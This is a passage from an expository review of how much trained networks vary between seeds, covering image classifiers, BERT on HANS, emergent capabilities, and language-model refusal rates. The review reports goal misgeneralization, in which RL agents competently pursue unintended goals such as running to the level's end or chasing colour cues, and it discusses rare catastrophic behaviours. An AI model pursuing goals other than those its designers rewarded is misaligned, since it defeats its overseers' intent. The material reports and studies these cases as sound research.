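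The spread also depends on what one measures. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs of a baseline recipe had average scores between 54.0 and 54.5 over a collection of tasks, but their BLiMP scores spanned 1.6 points. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a wider contrast between three runs that fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek, changing only the seed. All three resulting models reasoned entirely in Greek, at average lengths between 132 and 152 words, but the share of responses without the required answer line ranged from 3% to 41%.

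## When an average over many inputs is the same in every run

Retraining a network changes many of its responses to individual inputs, as happened with the Hebb students and the Pythia models. A disposition is an average over many responses, so these changes may cancel out. That depends on whether responses to different inputs vary independently from run to run or tend to change together.

### What more test inputs can remove

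Score each response 1 if it shows the behavior and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose that, over runs of one recipe, the response to each input has variance s², and responses to two different inputs have an average correlation of r. The sum of n responses then has variance ns² from the individual inputs plus n(n − 1)rs² from the pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of their mean:

s² [r + (1 − r)/n]

Adding test inputs shrinks (1 − r)/n but does not change rs², the run-to-run variance of the disposition. This variance is zero only if responses to different inputs vary independently, or if their positive and negative correlations cancel. When responses vary more on some inputs than on others, the formula still holds with s² as the average variance and rs² as the average covariance between responses to two different inputs.

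Suppose that half of all runs refuse any given prompt, so s is 0.5. The standard deviation of the refusal rate between runs, in percentage points, is then:

| Test prompts n | r = 0 | r = 0.001 | r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 22.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 22.4 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.6 | 22.4 |

At r = 0, two models tested on 10,000 prompts will have nearly the same refusal rate, although they respond differently to half the prompts. At r = 0.2, their rates differ by more than 21 percentage points about half the time, and a larger test set hardly changes this. With more than about 1,000 prompts, even a correlation of 0.001 adds more to the variance than the limited size of the test does.

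*Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) uses the same split to plan experiments. In its case study, a researcher wants to show that two training methods perform within 0.01 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1. Even if the methods are exactly equal, the researcher needs about twelve runs of each for an 80% chance of success. With two runs of each, the chance is about 3%. A larger test set helps only until the variance between runs dominates.

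Models that sample their responses add another kind of noise, because the same model can respond differently to the same input. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) separates this noise from the other sources in a study of agents that explore maps. If each model makes m attempts at each of n inputs, the variance of the measured score between runs is

A + B/n + C/(nm)

Here A is the run-to-run variance of the disposition, B arises because particular inputs are easier for some runs than for others, and C is sampling noise. Repeating the same prompts reduces only C. Sampling noise should average out over inputs if each response is sampled independently. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) found dependence between a model's answers to different questions only where the experimenters reused sampling seeds or prompts.

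### Sixty thousand runs of one recipe

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) measured how close image classifiers come to r = 0. Jordan trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 at each of four training lengths: 0, 4, 16 and 64 epochs (passes through the training images). Only the random seed changed between runs of the same length. After 64 epochs, the average accuracy on the 10,000 test images was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points between runs. The best run was 1.4 percentage points more accurate than the worst.

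If the best runs were really better, they would also do better on other images. Jordan split the test set into two halves of 5,000 images and ranked the 64-epoch runs by their accuracy on one half. On the other half, the top quarter beat the average by only 0.02 points, and the top run didn't beat it. After short training, runs that did well on one half usually did well on the other too.

Jordan then compared each run to a series of independent flips of biased coins, one for each test image. If ε is the share of runs that misclassify a given image, the variance of the test error under independence is the sum of ε(1 − ε) over the n images, divided by n². This predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points for the 64-epoch runs, very close to the observed 0.149. Independence also closely predicted how often runs classified both images in a pair correctly. In one pair, 36.2% of runs got the first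 image right and 60.7% got the second right, so independence predicts that 21.97% got both right, and 21.83% did.

Of the 50 million pairs of test images, only five deviated from independence by more than two percentage points. This is weaker evidence of independence than it seems, because small correlations add up. If every pair deviated by a hundredth of a percentage point in the same direction, the networks' true error would have a standard deviation of one percentage point between runs. The variance of the whole test score is more informative because it includes every pair.

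Jordan's estimator uses it to calculate the run-to-run variance:

[n/(n − 1)] × [variance of test error over runs − (1/n²) × sum over images of ε(1 − ε)]

This equals the average covariance between two different test images, rs² in the formula above. The proof holds whatever the researcher scores, so the estimator could be applied to refusals as well as errors. For the CIFAR-10 networks, the estimator gives the following results, with the average correlations calculated from the other columns.

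| Epochs | Standard deviation on the test set | If errors were independent | Standard deviation of the true error | Average correlation r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.56% | 0.22% | 0.52% | 0.0006 |
| 64 | 0.149% | 0.145% | 0.033% | 0.000005 |

After 64 epochs, the variance of the true error across runs is only about 5% of the variance on the test set. The test set would need about 190,000 images for real differences between runs to contribute as much variance as chance on individual images. Jordan needed many runs to detect these differences, because with 100 runs the estimate of the test-set variance would itself be uncertain by about 14%.

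The networks still made different mistakes. In Jordan's 128-epoch runs, two networks trained with different seeds disagreed on 5.19% of test images. Two trained with the same seed disagreed on 5.14% if Jordan multiplied a single starting weight in one of them by 1.001. In 4,000 runs of 64 epochs, changing only the starting weights produced a standard deviation of 0.158 points, compared with 0.160 when the data order and the random changes to the training images varied as well. The sources of randomness therefore don't add separate amounts of variation that a developer could remove one at a time.

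In *The Butterfly Effect* (2025), Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues likewise found that tiny changes early in training reliably make otherwise identical runs diverge, although the effect fades quickly as training proceeds. Language models may behave similarly. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the final loss of models with 300 million parameters had a standard deviation of 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. With five models per condition, the differences between these standard deviations are well within the margin of error.

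### Why equally good networks get different test scores

Jordan attributes the spread on the test set to calibration, a property of repeated runs that Jiang and colleagues described in 2021. If the runs are calibrated, among the images that 30–40% of runs classify as cats, 30–40% really are cats.

With two classes, this determines the spread. Consider the inputs that a share q of runs label positive. By calibration, a share q of these inputs really are positive. A run mislabels a positive input with probability 1 − q and a negative one with probability q, so the average error on these inputs is q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q). The variance of each response over runs is q(1 − q), exactly half the error. Averaged over all inputs, s² is therefore half the error rate. If r is negligible, the variance on a test set of n inputs is

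error rate / (2n)

With an error rate of 10% and 10,000 test inputs, the standard deviation is 0.22 percentage points. Jordan checked the formula on all 511 ways of dividing the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups, and its predictions closely matched the observed spread (R² = 0.996). With k classes, calibration implies only that the variance is at least the error rate divided by kn. For the ten-class networks, this lower bound corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.075 points, half of what Jordan observed.

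Calibration explains why test scores vary, but not why the run-to-run variance is so small. It also doesn't guarantee that other dispositions are stable. Suppose half of all inputs are positive, with no pattern to learn, and half the runs label every input positive while the other half label every input negative. These runs are perfectly calibrated, and each has an error of exactly 50%, but the share of inputs a run labels positive is either 100% or 0%. The errors self-average because a run that gets the positive inputs right gets the negative ones wrong, so the covariances cancel. The share labeled positive doesn't self-average, because the labels all change together from run to run.

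Jordan (2024), in *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU*, repeated the measurement with a much faster recipe, using 10,000 runs in each of six settings. The true error had a standard deviation of 0.018 to 0.037 points across runs, and its variance was 18 to 50 times smaller than the variance on the test set. These networks trained for at most about 20 epochs, so Jordan concludes that low run-to-run variance depends more on how fast training converges than on how long it lasts. Averaging each network's predictions over shifted and mirrored copies of an image reduced the spread on the test set and, as the calibration argument implies, made the runs less well calibrated.

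Jordan found the smallest run-to-run variance in networks that were 1.5 times as wide but also trained 1.5 times as long. Because the longer training could have lowered the variance, the result doesn't show that variance falls with size, which self-averaging requires.

### Recipes whose runs really differ

Jordan also found training recipes with substantial run-to-run variance. One used BERT, an early language model with a Base and a Large version. Jordan fine-tuned each version 1,000 times to recognize whether two sentences have the same meaning. True accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.21 points for BERT-Base and 2.08 for BERT-Large. Differences in true accuracy accounted for about 7% of the variance in test-set accuracy for BERT-Base and 86% for BERT-Large. Training several models and keeping the best would therefore help with BERT-Large but hardly at all with BERT-Base.

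Such instability may barely show in the spread on a test set. When Jordan doubled the learning rate of the CIFAR-10 recipe from 0.5 to 1.0, the test-set standard deviation rose only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but the estimated run-to-run variance increased fivefold.

Runs also differ more when the test data come from a different source than the training data. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet and estimated a standard deviation of 0.034 points for their true accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images. On sketches of the same kinds of objects, the standard deviation was 0.257 points, which makes the variance 57 times as large. Networks that did well on sketches tended to do slightly better on a second collection that also contained many sketch-like images, but not on ObjectNet, whose images also differ from the training data. The differences therefore seem specific to the kind of image rather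 than due to a general ability to handle unfamiliar data. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) reports a much larger contrast for a speech-recognition recipe. Over six runs, its word error rate ranged over 0.04 points on held-out LibriSpeech recordings but 8.57 points on Common Voice recordings.

For *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter language models that differed only in their starting weights. Their published scores allow a rough test for shared variation. If responses vary independently over runs, the variance of the score is at most a(1 − a)/n, where a is the average score. An observed variance well above this bound implies that r is positive.

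On MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, the ceiling is a standard deviation of 0.37 points. The models' scores had a standard deviation of 0.49 points at the end of training and 0.57 on average over the 21 saved stages. The scores were close to chance, so the excess may have arisen because each model favored a particular answer letter, which would affect every question at once. When the models chose among the answer texts instead of the letters, the standard deviation at the end of training was 0.12 points, below that format's ceiling of 0.41. Ten models are too few to measure the difference precisely, but the comparison suggests that the question format alone can create shared variation.

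Some recent training methods produce much larger correlations. In *Projected Distillation* (2026), three runs of one recipe scored 74.9%, 31.1% and 68.8% on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems. If the responses were independent, the standard deviation of these scores would be at most 2.2 points, but it was 24. That implies an average correlation of at least 0.23, although three runs give only a rough estimate. Testing the same model again with new samples typically changed its score by about 0.6 points on the larger test sets. A narrow error bar for one model therefore doesn't show how well the next run will do. In the Greek fine-tuning experiments of *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, the spread between runs was about twice the usual error bar for sampling test questions.

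*Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) reports a bimodal result in its hardest setting, with about 40% of runs scoring near 0.09 and 60% near 0.80. The evidence for two clusters is suggestive at best, since there were only ten runs and a statistical test for more than one cluster gave p = 0.07. In repeated runs that varied the seed and the training data separately, the seed had only a small effect, and most of the variance came from which batch of the original model's attempts was used for training. When the runs used subsamples of one batch instead of separate batches, the spread halved and none of 24 runs scored below 0.10, compared with three of ten before. An experiment that changes only the seed could also miss this variation.

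### When the behavior is rare

Jordan's CIFAR-10 networks misclassify about one image in 18. Developers also worry about much rarer behaviors, for which a small variance between runs can be misleading. Suppose the natural logarithm of a behavior's rate is normally distributed across runs with a standard deviation of 2, and the median rate is 1 in 100,000. The rate itself then has a standard deviation of only 0.054 percentage points, not much more than the standard deviation of the true error of Jordan's networks. But in one run in 44, the behavior is at least 55 times as common as in the median run.

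It is natural to assume that log p is normally distributed for behaviors that require several things to happen together. *Competing with sampling*, from the AI alignment theory group ARC, gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The rate p is then the product of three probabilities, so log p is the sum of their logarithms. If each probability varies independently between runs by a typical factor of about 3, log p has a standard deviation of about 2.

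The mean of p is e^(σ²/2) times its median, where σ is the standard deviation of log p. For σ = 2, the ratio is e², or about 7.4.

| Standard deviation of log p | Mean of p divided by its median | Runs with p below the mean | Share of the mean due to the top 1% of runs | Chance that the next run's p is at least 10 times the tested run's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 60% | 3% | 0.06% |
| 1 | 1.6 | 69% | 9% | 5% |
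| 2 | 7.4 | 84% | 37% | 21% |
| 3 | 90 | 93% | 75% | 29% |

As with 2^X in the coin-flip example, a few extreme cases dominate the average. For σ = 2, a developer who measures p perfectly in one model will probably get a value below the recipe's average. If the developer then retrains, the behavior has about a one-in-five chance of being at least ten times as common in the new model as in the tested one.

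A developer normally can't measure p exactly. If one model shows no sign of the behavior in 10,000 test prompts, the developer can rule out a rate above about 3 in 10,000 for that model with 95% confidence. But if the median rate across runs is 1 in 100,000 and σ is 2, about one run in 22 exceeds this limit. Testing the same model on more prompts would reveal little about those runs.

Testing ten models would help to estimate the median, because the average of log p would have a standard error of 0.63, or a factor of about 1.9 in p. It would help less with the mean, because half of the mean comes from the one run in 44 with the highest rates, and a sample of ten has a 79% chance of including no such runs. Estimating the mean directly to within 10% would take more than 5,000 runs. One could instead calculate the mean from the median and σ, but this assumes that log p remains normal at the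 extremes, which ten runs can't confirm.

Better methods of analyzing a single model would solve only part of the problem, because each result would apply only to the model analyzed. ARC notes that random sampling is an extremely slow way to estimate a rare rate, and hopes to calculate the rate from the network's structure instead. In ARC's example, about three million samples would be enough to estimate how often each of the three conditions occurs, whereas observing the catastrophe directly would take around 10^18. The developer would have to repeat the calculation after retraining. ARC's proposal allows for this by having an algorithm build the required explanation alongside each training run.

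How much rare behaviors vary is an empirical question. The disagreement Fehlauer and colleagues found on rare tokens is consistent with a larger relative spread for rare outputs, but it doesn't establish a value for σ.

### What a disposition needs to self-average

The relevant size for deciding whether a disposition self-averages is the number of contributions that shape the model's behavior, such as those of its hidden units or training examples. The number of test inputs doesn't count, because a developer can increase it without changing the model. Self-averaging would follow if the contributions met three conditions.

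For an average to be nearly the same in every run, it must include many contributions that vary almost independently over runs. Suppose the behavior depends on u, the average of M contributions, each with variance v and with an average correlation of c between them. The formula for test responses applies again, so the variance of u is v[c + (1 − c)/M], which goes to zero only if c goes to zero as M grows. The neural tangent kernel of a wide network meets this condition at the start of training, but developers can't assume it still holds afterward, because training adjusts all the units together.

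The disposition must also change smoothly with u. With 10,000 independent contributions of variance 1, u has a standard deviation of 0.01. If the refusal rate rises by 50 points for each unit of u, it varies by only half a point between runs. But if the model refuses every request when u is above some threshold and none when it is below, nearly all runs will agree when the mean of u is 0.1 away from the threshold, and they will split evenly when the mean is exactly at the threshold. A rare behavior with probability p can also fail this condition if log p is the sum of M independent contributions instead of their average, because its standard deviation then grows as √M.

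Finally, there must be no shared switch, a single random outcome of training that changes the responses to many inputs at once. If the switch is on in a share w of runs, and the behavior has rate a when it is on and b when it is off, the run-to-run variance is at least w(1 − w)(a − b)². Adding other contributions doesn't reduce this lower bound. In the two-cluster task, the signs of the two output weights were such a switch because they determined whether a network misclassified an entire cluster.

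*From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) describes what looks like a single factor affecting many attempts at once in robots that learn from human demonstrations. Runs of SmolVLA, a model that controls a robot arm, differed in whether the arm started moving at all, apparently because some runs had learned more strongly than others to copy the idle period at the beginning of the demonstrations. If the arm never starts, the attempt fails whatever else the model has learned. The experimenters detected no difference between runs of π0.5, another model trained to control the arm.

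## Behavior on unfamiliar inputs across repeated runs

### When the data fit two rules

A shared switch can arise whenever more than one rule fits the training data. Suppose a network learns to sort pictures, and every positive example is red and round while every negative example is neither. The rules "red" and "round" give the same answers on every training input, so the training loss can't favor either one, but they disagree about a green ball. More test pictures from the same source wouldn't reveal which rule the network learned, because both rules fit those too.

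D'Amour and colleagues named this problem underspecification. They retrained models in several domains with new seeds and found that performance stayed the same on the test set but changed on data from elsewhere (summarized in Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023, *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*).

Underspecification alone doesn't make runs differ, because the recipe may strongly favor one of the rules. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, describe how this works in Bayesian learning, using a theory by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe. After n examples, the odds of a solution u against a solution v are roughly

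n^(λ_v − λ_u) × exp(n(L_v − L_u))

Here L is the training loss per example and λ measures how complex a solution is. If the two solutions have equal loss, the exponential is 1, and the probability of the simpler solution relative to the other grows as a power of n. If λ differs by 1 and there are 10,000 examples, the simpler solution is about 10,000 times as likely, so nearly every run would learn it. Runs would differ by chance only if the two solutions were almost equally complex.

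If some examples separate the rules, the exponential eventually dominates, but this can take a lot of data. When the simpler rule has a λ lower by 10 and a loss higher by 0.001, the posterior favors it until about 117,000 examples. But as Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues caution, stochastic gradient descent doesn't necessarily find the weights that the posterior favors, so only repeated training can show how often the learned rule depends on chance.

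### One hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. For each pair, the model has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Every run began with the same pretrained BERT and differed only in the starting weights of a small classifier on top and the order of the examples.

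On 9,815 new MNLI sentence pairs, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. Two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs on average. If their disagreements were independent from one sentence pair to the next, the scores would have a standard deviation of at most 0.19 percentage points, and 100 runs would typically span about 0.9 points. The actual span was only a little wider, at 1.2 points, so little of the variation between runs was shared across inputs of this familiar kind.

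McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, a test set that separates syntax from word overlap. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", although the words are the same. A model that treats shared words as a sign of implication gets every such pair wrong, while guessing would score 50%.

| Pairs in which shared words mislead | Lowest score | Mean | Highest score | Standard deviation |
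|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% | 17 points |
| Prepositional phrase | 4% | 41% | 76% | 18 points |
| Relative clause | 9% | 33% | 67% | 14 points |
| Conjunction | 12% | 45% | 72% | 15 points |
| Passive | 0% | 1% | 4% | 1 point |

If a model's responses to the swapped pairs were independent, scores would vary this much between runs only with about five pairs in the test. With a large test, the spread implies an average correlation of at least 0.19 between a model's responses to different pairs. On the passives, however, nearly all the runs agreed on the wrong answer, so agreement between runs is not evidence that a training recipe teaches the intended rule.

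McCoy and colleagues suspect that the loss has many minima that training is about equally likely to reach, so small random differences determine which one it reaches. They expect even more variation if BERT's pretraining is repeated too. They also cite earlier experiments on artificial tasks, including one in which Weber and colleagues trained 50 networks. All 50 scored above 99% on familiar inputs, but their scores on an unfamiliar set ranged from nearly 0% to over 90%.

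Juneja and colleagues later examined the weights of the 100 BERT models. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that they found the models that did relatively well on the overlap pairs in separate basins of the training loss from those that failed. Low-loss paths connect models in the same basin but not models in different basins. In the two-cluster task of Ben Arous and colleagues, a higher training loss identified the bad runs, but the ordinary MNLI score gives almost no indication of which BERT models fail on the overlap pairs.

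### Settling on a grammatical rule

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, studied a task with two competing rules. They trained small transformers from scratch, with 50 seeds per data set, to turn statements into questions by moving an auxiliary verb such as "does" to the front. The hierarchical rule, which is correct in English, moves the auxiliary of the main clause. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary in the statement. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the linear rule produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

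Every question in the training data fits both rules, but the unfamiliar test sentences fit only the hierarchical one. A model that always follows the hierarchical rule therefore scores 100% on the unfamiliar sentences, and one that always follows the linear rule scores 0%. Either model would score 100% on familiar sentences, as all the trained models did.

The models were also trained to copy statements, and these statements influenced which rule they learned. Some were center-embedded, with a clause interrupting the main clause, as in the unicorn example. Others were right-branching, with the extra clause at the end. None of the 50 runs learned the hierarchical rule when the training data contained no center-embedded statements, but the runs strongly favored it when all the copied statements were center-embedded.

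Qin and colleagues then mixed right-branching and center-embedded statements. With 99% right-branching statements, the runs consistently learned the linear rule. With more balanced mixtures, some runs settled at scores near 0% or near 100%, while others kept swinging between the rules and could finish anywhere in between. The scores are clearly bimodal only if one leaves out these unsettled runs. Even 1% of right-branching statements in otherwise center-embedded data made the hierarchical rule much less likely.

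Qin and colleagues also varied the number of different sentence structures among the center-embedded statements, while keeping the number of statements fixed. With fewer than five structures, training was stable, but the models memorized those structures and learned no general rule. With 5 to 20, the results were unstable. With 50 or more, the runs reliably learned the hierarchical rule. A modest increase in variety can therefore make runs less alike, even though a larger increase makes them agree.

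On the original version of the data, the runs began to differ on the unfamiliar sentences only after their training loss had converged. Just after convergence, every run scored 0% on these sentences, so a developer who stopped all the runs at that point would have found perfect agreement on the linear rule. Some runs' scores were still fluctuating at the end of training, so their final rule depended on when training stopped.

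In the solvable models with competing branches, chance determines the branch over a range of conditions that shrinks as the system grows. Qin and colleagues used one model size for each task, so their results can't show whether the range of unstable mixtures also shrinks as models grow.

### A gradual change that looks like a jump

Language models sometimes show no ability at a task until they reach a certain size, and then improve abruptly. Researchers call such abilities emergent. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, argue that many of these jumps come from plotting one run per size when the runs at each size form two clusters. They tested this on four tasks:

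| Task | Runs per setting | What they varied |
|---|---|---|
| Add numbers of 40 digits after training on up to 35 | 200 | Depth from 1 to 12 layers, or width from 64 to 768 |
| Count through 60 numbers after training on up to 30 | 250 | Depth from 1 to 8 layers, or width from 64 to 1,024 |
| Answer MMLU multiple-choice questions | 80 | Share of MMLU examples in the training data, and model size (0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters) |
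| Form questions, as in the experiments of Qin and colleagues | 80 | Share of center-embedded statements, and depth from 3 to 6 layers |

On the addition task, the smallest models all failed on long numbers. When Zhao and colleagues varied depth, a second cluster of highly successful runs appeared suddenly at three layers. When they varied width, it appeared at 128. Most runs at these sizes still failed. As the models grew further, the share of runs with at least 20% accuracy and the average accuracy of those runs rose gradually, but the most common score jumped from low to high once the successful cluster became the larger one.

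Suppose, for example, that a run scores either 0 or 100, and the chance of success at five successive model sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average score rises by a steady 20 points per size. But a researcher who trains one model at each size has a 57% chance of getting a scaling curve with a single jump from 0 to 100, at any of four places, and a 41% chance of getting one that falls at least once as the models grow. Using the same seed at every size doesn't help because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, the starting weights it produces at different sizes aren't meaningfully related.

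The runs also formed two clusters when Zhao and colleagues measured the highest loss on any token in each answer, which changes continuously with the model's probabilities. They added this measure because strict scoring might itself create the clusters. The addition task counts an answer as wrong if a single digit is wrong, so a small difference in skill could produce a large difference in score.

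For MMLU, the researchers replaced the final attention layer and output layer of the pretrained model Qwen2.5 with random weights, then trained the whole model on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. With 5% MMLU examples, most runs of the smaller model scored near 0% because they didn't produce answers in the required format. With 10%, the runs formed two clusters, one near 0% and the other at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing. With more than 20%, all 80 runs scored around 25% or higher. The loss on MMLU questions was also significantly bimodal across runs at 10%, whereas the training loss formed a single smooth peak.

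These MMLU runs are a limited substitute for independent training. They shared nearly all their pretrained weights, and the two clusters differed mainly in whether the model had relearned the answer format. The other three tasks used small models trained from scratch.

If each run scores either 0 or 100, and scores 100 with probability p, the relative variance of the score is (1 − p)/p. The score therefore self-averages if p approaches 1 as models grow, but not if p settles at some value between 0 and 1. On the counting task, the cluster of failed runs disappeared at the largest widths and depths. On the addition task it did not disappear, though it might have in larger models.

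### Do agents pursue the same wrong goal?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent remains competent in an unfamiliar setting but pursues something other than what its designers rewarded. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) first demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In the video game CoinRun, they rewarded agents for reaching a coin that always lay at the right end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end. In another experiment, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time.

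Langosco and colleagues state that this behavior was consistent across multiple seeds, but they do not report the number of seeds or the results for each one. A single run took about 30 hours on a graphics processor, so hundreds of repetitions would take thousands of processor hours.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek made the maze small enough to train an agent in 40 minutes, and they trained more than 1,000 agents. Within each experiment, they changed only the seed, which determined both the starting weights and the training mazes. They first trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line and tested each in 1,000 new mazes. When the agents had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, most strongly preferred the gem, although several had no preference. This seems to confirm that the agents learned to pursue yellow things.

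But when Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line, while others still chose the gem. Nearly all remained competent. This happens because the agents receive images as separate red, green and blue channels. Yellow is bright in both the red and green channels, so an agent can find a yellow line using either. To an agent that relies on the green channel, a green line looks the same as a yellow one. In mazes with black backgrounds, agents choosing between a red line and a green line split roughly evenly, and many showed no strong preference.

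The recipe therefore left the choice of channel to chance, and the original test largely hid this. The textured backgrounds in the first experiment weren't equally bright in all channels, which Ramanauskas and Şimşek think is why the red line gave more uniform results. Agreement between runs on one pair of objects doesn't show that the agents learned the same goal, since they may behave differently on another pair.

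The choice of channel only partly explains the agents' preferences. On black backgrounds, an agent's preference between the red and green lines accounted for 56% of the variance in its preference between the gem and the red line. Agents that learned to reach a red line had only one channel to use, yet they split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek had no explanation for this split.

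Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, exactly one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. A thousand test mazes are enough to rule out measurement noise. But this agent was found by searching many measurements for anything unusual, and such a search is likely to find some outliers. One case in 512 also gives only a rough estimate of the true rate, which could be anywhere from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90. If the rate is 1 in 512, there is a 98% chance that ten repeated runs would include no such agent.

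Other experiments vary the training procedure more than the random seed. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents in one or two stages to reach objects of particular shapes and colors, then offered them unfamiliar pairs of objects. Preferences from the first stage persisted through the second, and reversing the stages could change the final preferences considerably. This path dependence comes from the developer's choices rather than from chance.

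Brown and Young could predict much of this behavior from the sequence of training goals, which would be impossible if chance determined most of it. But they trained only one agent per sequence, so they can't tell how much of their prediction error came from variation between runs. They also made their 96 two-stage agents by further training copies of just 12 first-stage agents, so a chance outcome in one first stage could affect eight agents.

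*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports averages over several seeds with standard errors. Readers can roughly judge from such figures how much the runs vary, but usually can't tell whether some agents learned the intended goal and others the wrong one, or all pursued a mixture of the two.

### Would larger models or more varied data remove the spread?

In some of these experiments, larger models varied less between runs. With 10% MMLU data, all runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached at least about the level of guessing, while those of the smaller model split. But in question formation, larger models varied more. With 90% center-embedded statements, three-layer models formed a single cluster around 70%, because they applied neither rule consistently. At six layers, most runs followed the hierarchical rule, while some followed the linear rule and scored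 0%. The larger models were better at applying a rule, so their scores depended more on which rule they followed.

On the counting task, widening the models first lowered the chance of success and then raised it, although the successful runs kept improving as width increased. In Jordan's experiment, the larger version of BERT varied more between runs, even on familiar data.

A pattern like this is natural when runs form two clusters. If each run scores either 0 or 100, the standard deviation is zero when all runs fail, rises to 50 points when half succeed, and returns to zero when all succeed. Comparing two model sizes could therefore show the spread growing or shrinking, depending on the fraction of runs that succeed at each size. If a still larger model can learn a third rule, the runs may split again.

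More varied data has worked better, provided the variation separates the intended goal from the wrong one. Langosco and colleagues normally trained their agents on 100,000 different levels, but the agents still learned the wrong goal because the coin was always at the end. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the results. In the Bayesian formula, these levels give the wrong goal a higher loss, so the evidence against it grows in proportion to the number of examples.

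Shah and colleagues report a similar effect in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). In a simple game with monsters, agents trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields after destroying all the monsters. Agents trained on 100-step episodes encountered situations without monsters and learned to stop. Both results concern which goal the agents learned, not how much individual runs differed. Data that only weakly separates two rules can also increase the spread between runs, as the mixtures of Qin and colleagues did.

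Someone can add examples that separate two rules only after noticing both. In the maze, an agent would have to see a green line that carries no reward to learn that the green channel isn't enough, and nobody would think of adding one without knowing that training didn't determine which channel the agent would use. One way to find such ambiguities is to train many agents and look for inputs on which they disagree. This can't reveal cases where every run has learned the same wrong rule, as with BERT and the passives.

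## Refusal, bias and misalignment in language models across repeated runs

### The rate of refusal and its pattern

Two language models can refuse the same share of a set of prompts without refusing the same prompts. The rate is the share refused, which is what a disposition measures. The pattern is the list of refusal probabilities, one for each prompt. Chang, Kuo and colleagues measured how much the rate and the pattern change from run to run, and found that the two depend on different parts of training (*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, 2026).

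Chang and colleagues took 1-billion-parameter base models, which have learned to predict text but not to act as assistants, from a public collection called DataDecide. The collection covers 25 data recipes, meaning training corpora that differ in source, filtering and mix, with three pretraining seeds for each. They gave every base model the same post-training, the stage that teaches it to refuse harmful requests. They did this twice per base model, changing only the seed that sets the order of the examples, which made 150 models in all. Each data recipe therefore defines a separate training recipe, with six runs that differ only in their seeds.

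Each model answered 3,212 prompts that a safe model should refuse, 20 times each, and an automatic judge labeled the refusals. With only 20 samples per prompt, even two identical models would show slightly different refusal patterns. To correct for this noise, Chang and colleagues divided the correlation between two models' patterns by √(ρ₁ρ₂), where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the models' reliabilities, estimated from how well each model's odd-numbered samples agreed with its even-numbered ones.

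The data recipe accounted for 49% of the variance in the refusal rate (95% interval 12–70%), the pretraining run for 32% (16–59%) and the post-training seed for 19% (11–37%). The intervals are wide, but on these estimates about half the variance remains after a developer has chosen the data. By the judge's labels, a single model's rate typically differed from the average for its data recipe by 3.4 percentage points, nearly as much as the 3.5-point standard deviation of the 25 recipe averages. When Chang and colleagues compared two data recipes using one model from each, they got the opposite order from the six-model averages in 23.4% of cases.

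A larger test set wouldn't reduce the variation between runs much. If refusals varied independently from prompt to prompt, the refusal rate over 3,212 prompts would have a standard deviation of at most about 0.9 points between runs. Most of the 3.4 points must therefore come from variation that many prompts share.

The pattern behaves differently. Two models that shared a pretraining run and differed only in their post-training seed had an average correlation of 0.984. A new pretraining run on the same data lowered this to 0.811, and changing the data recipe as well lowered it only slightly further, to 0.779. The three correlations ranked in the same order for all 25 data recipes.

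These correlations allow a rough comparison with the variance in the rate. The correlation between models from different data recipes is 0.221 below 1. The new pretraining run accounts for 0.173 of that gap, the new data recipe for 0.032, and the new post-training seed for 0.016.

| Source of the difference | Share of the variance in the refusal rate | Share of the differences in the pattern |
|---|---|---|
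| Data recipe | 49% | 14% |
| Pretraining run | 32% | 78% |
| Post-training seed | 19% | 7% |

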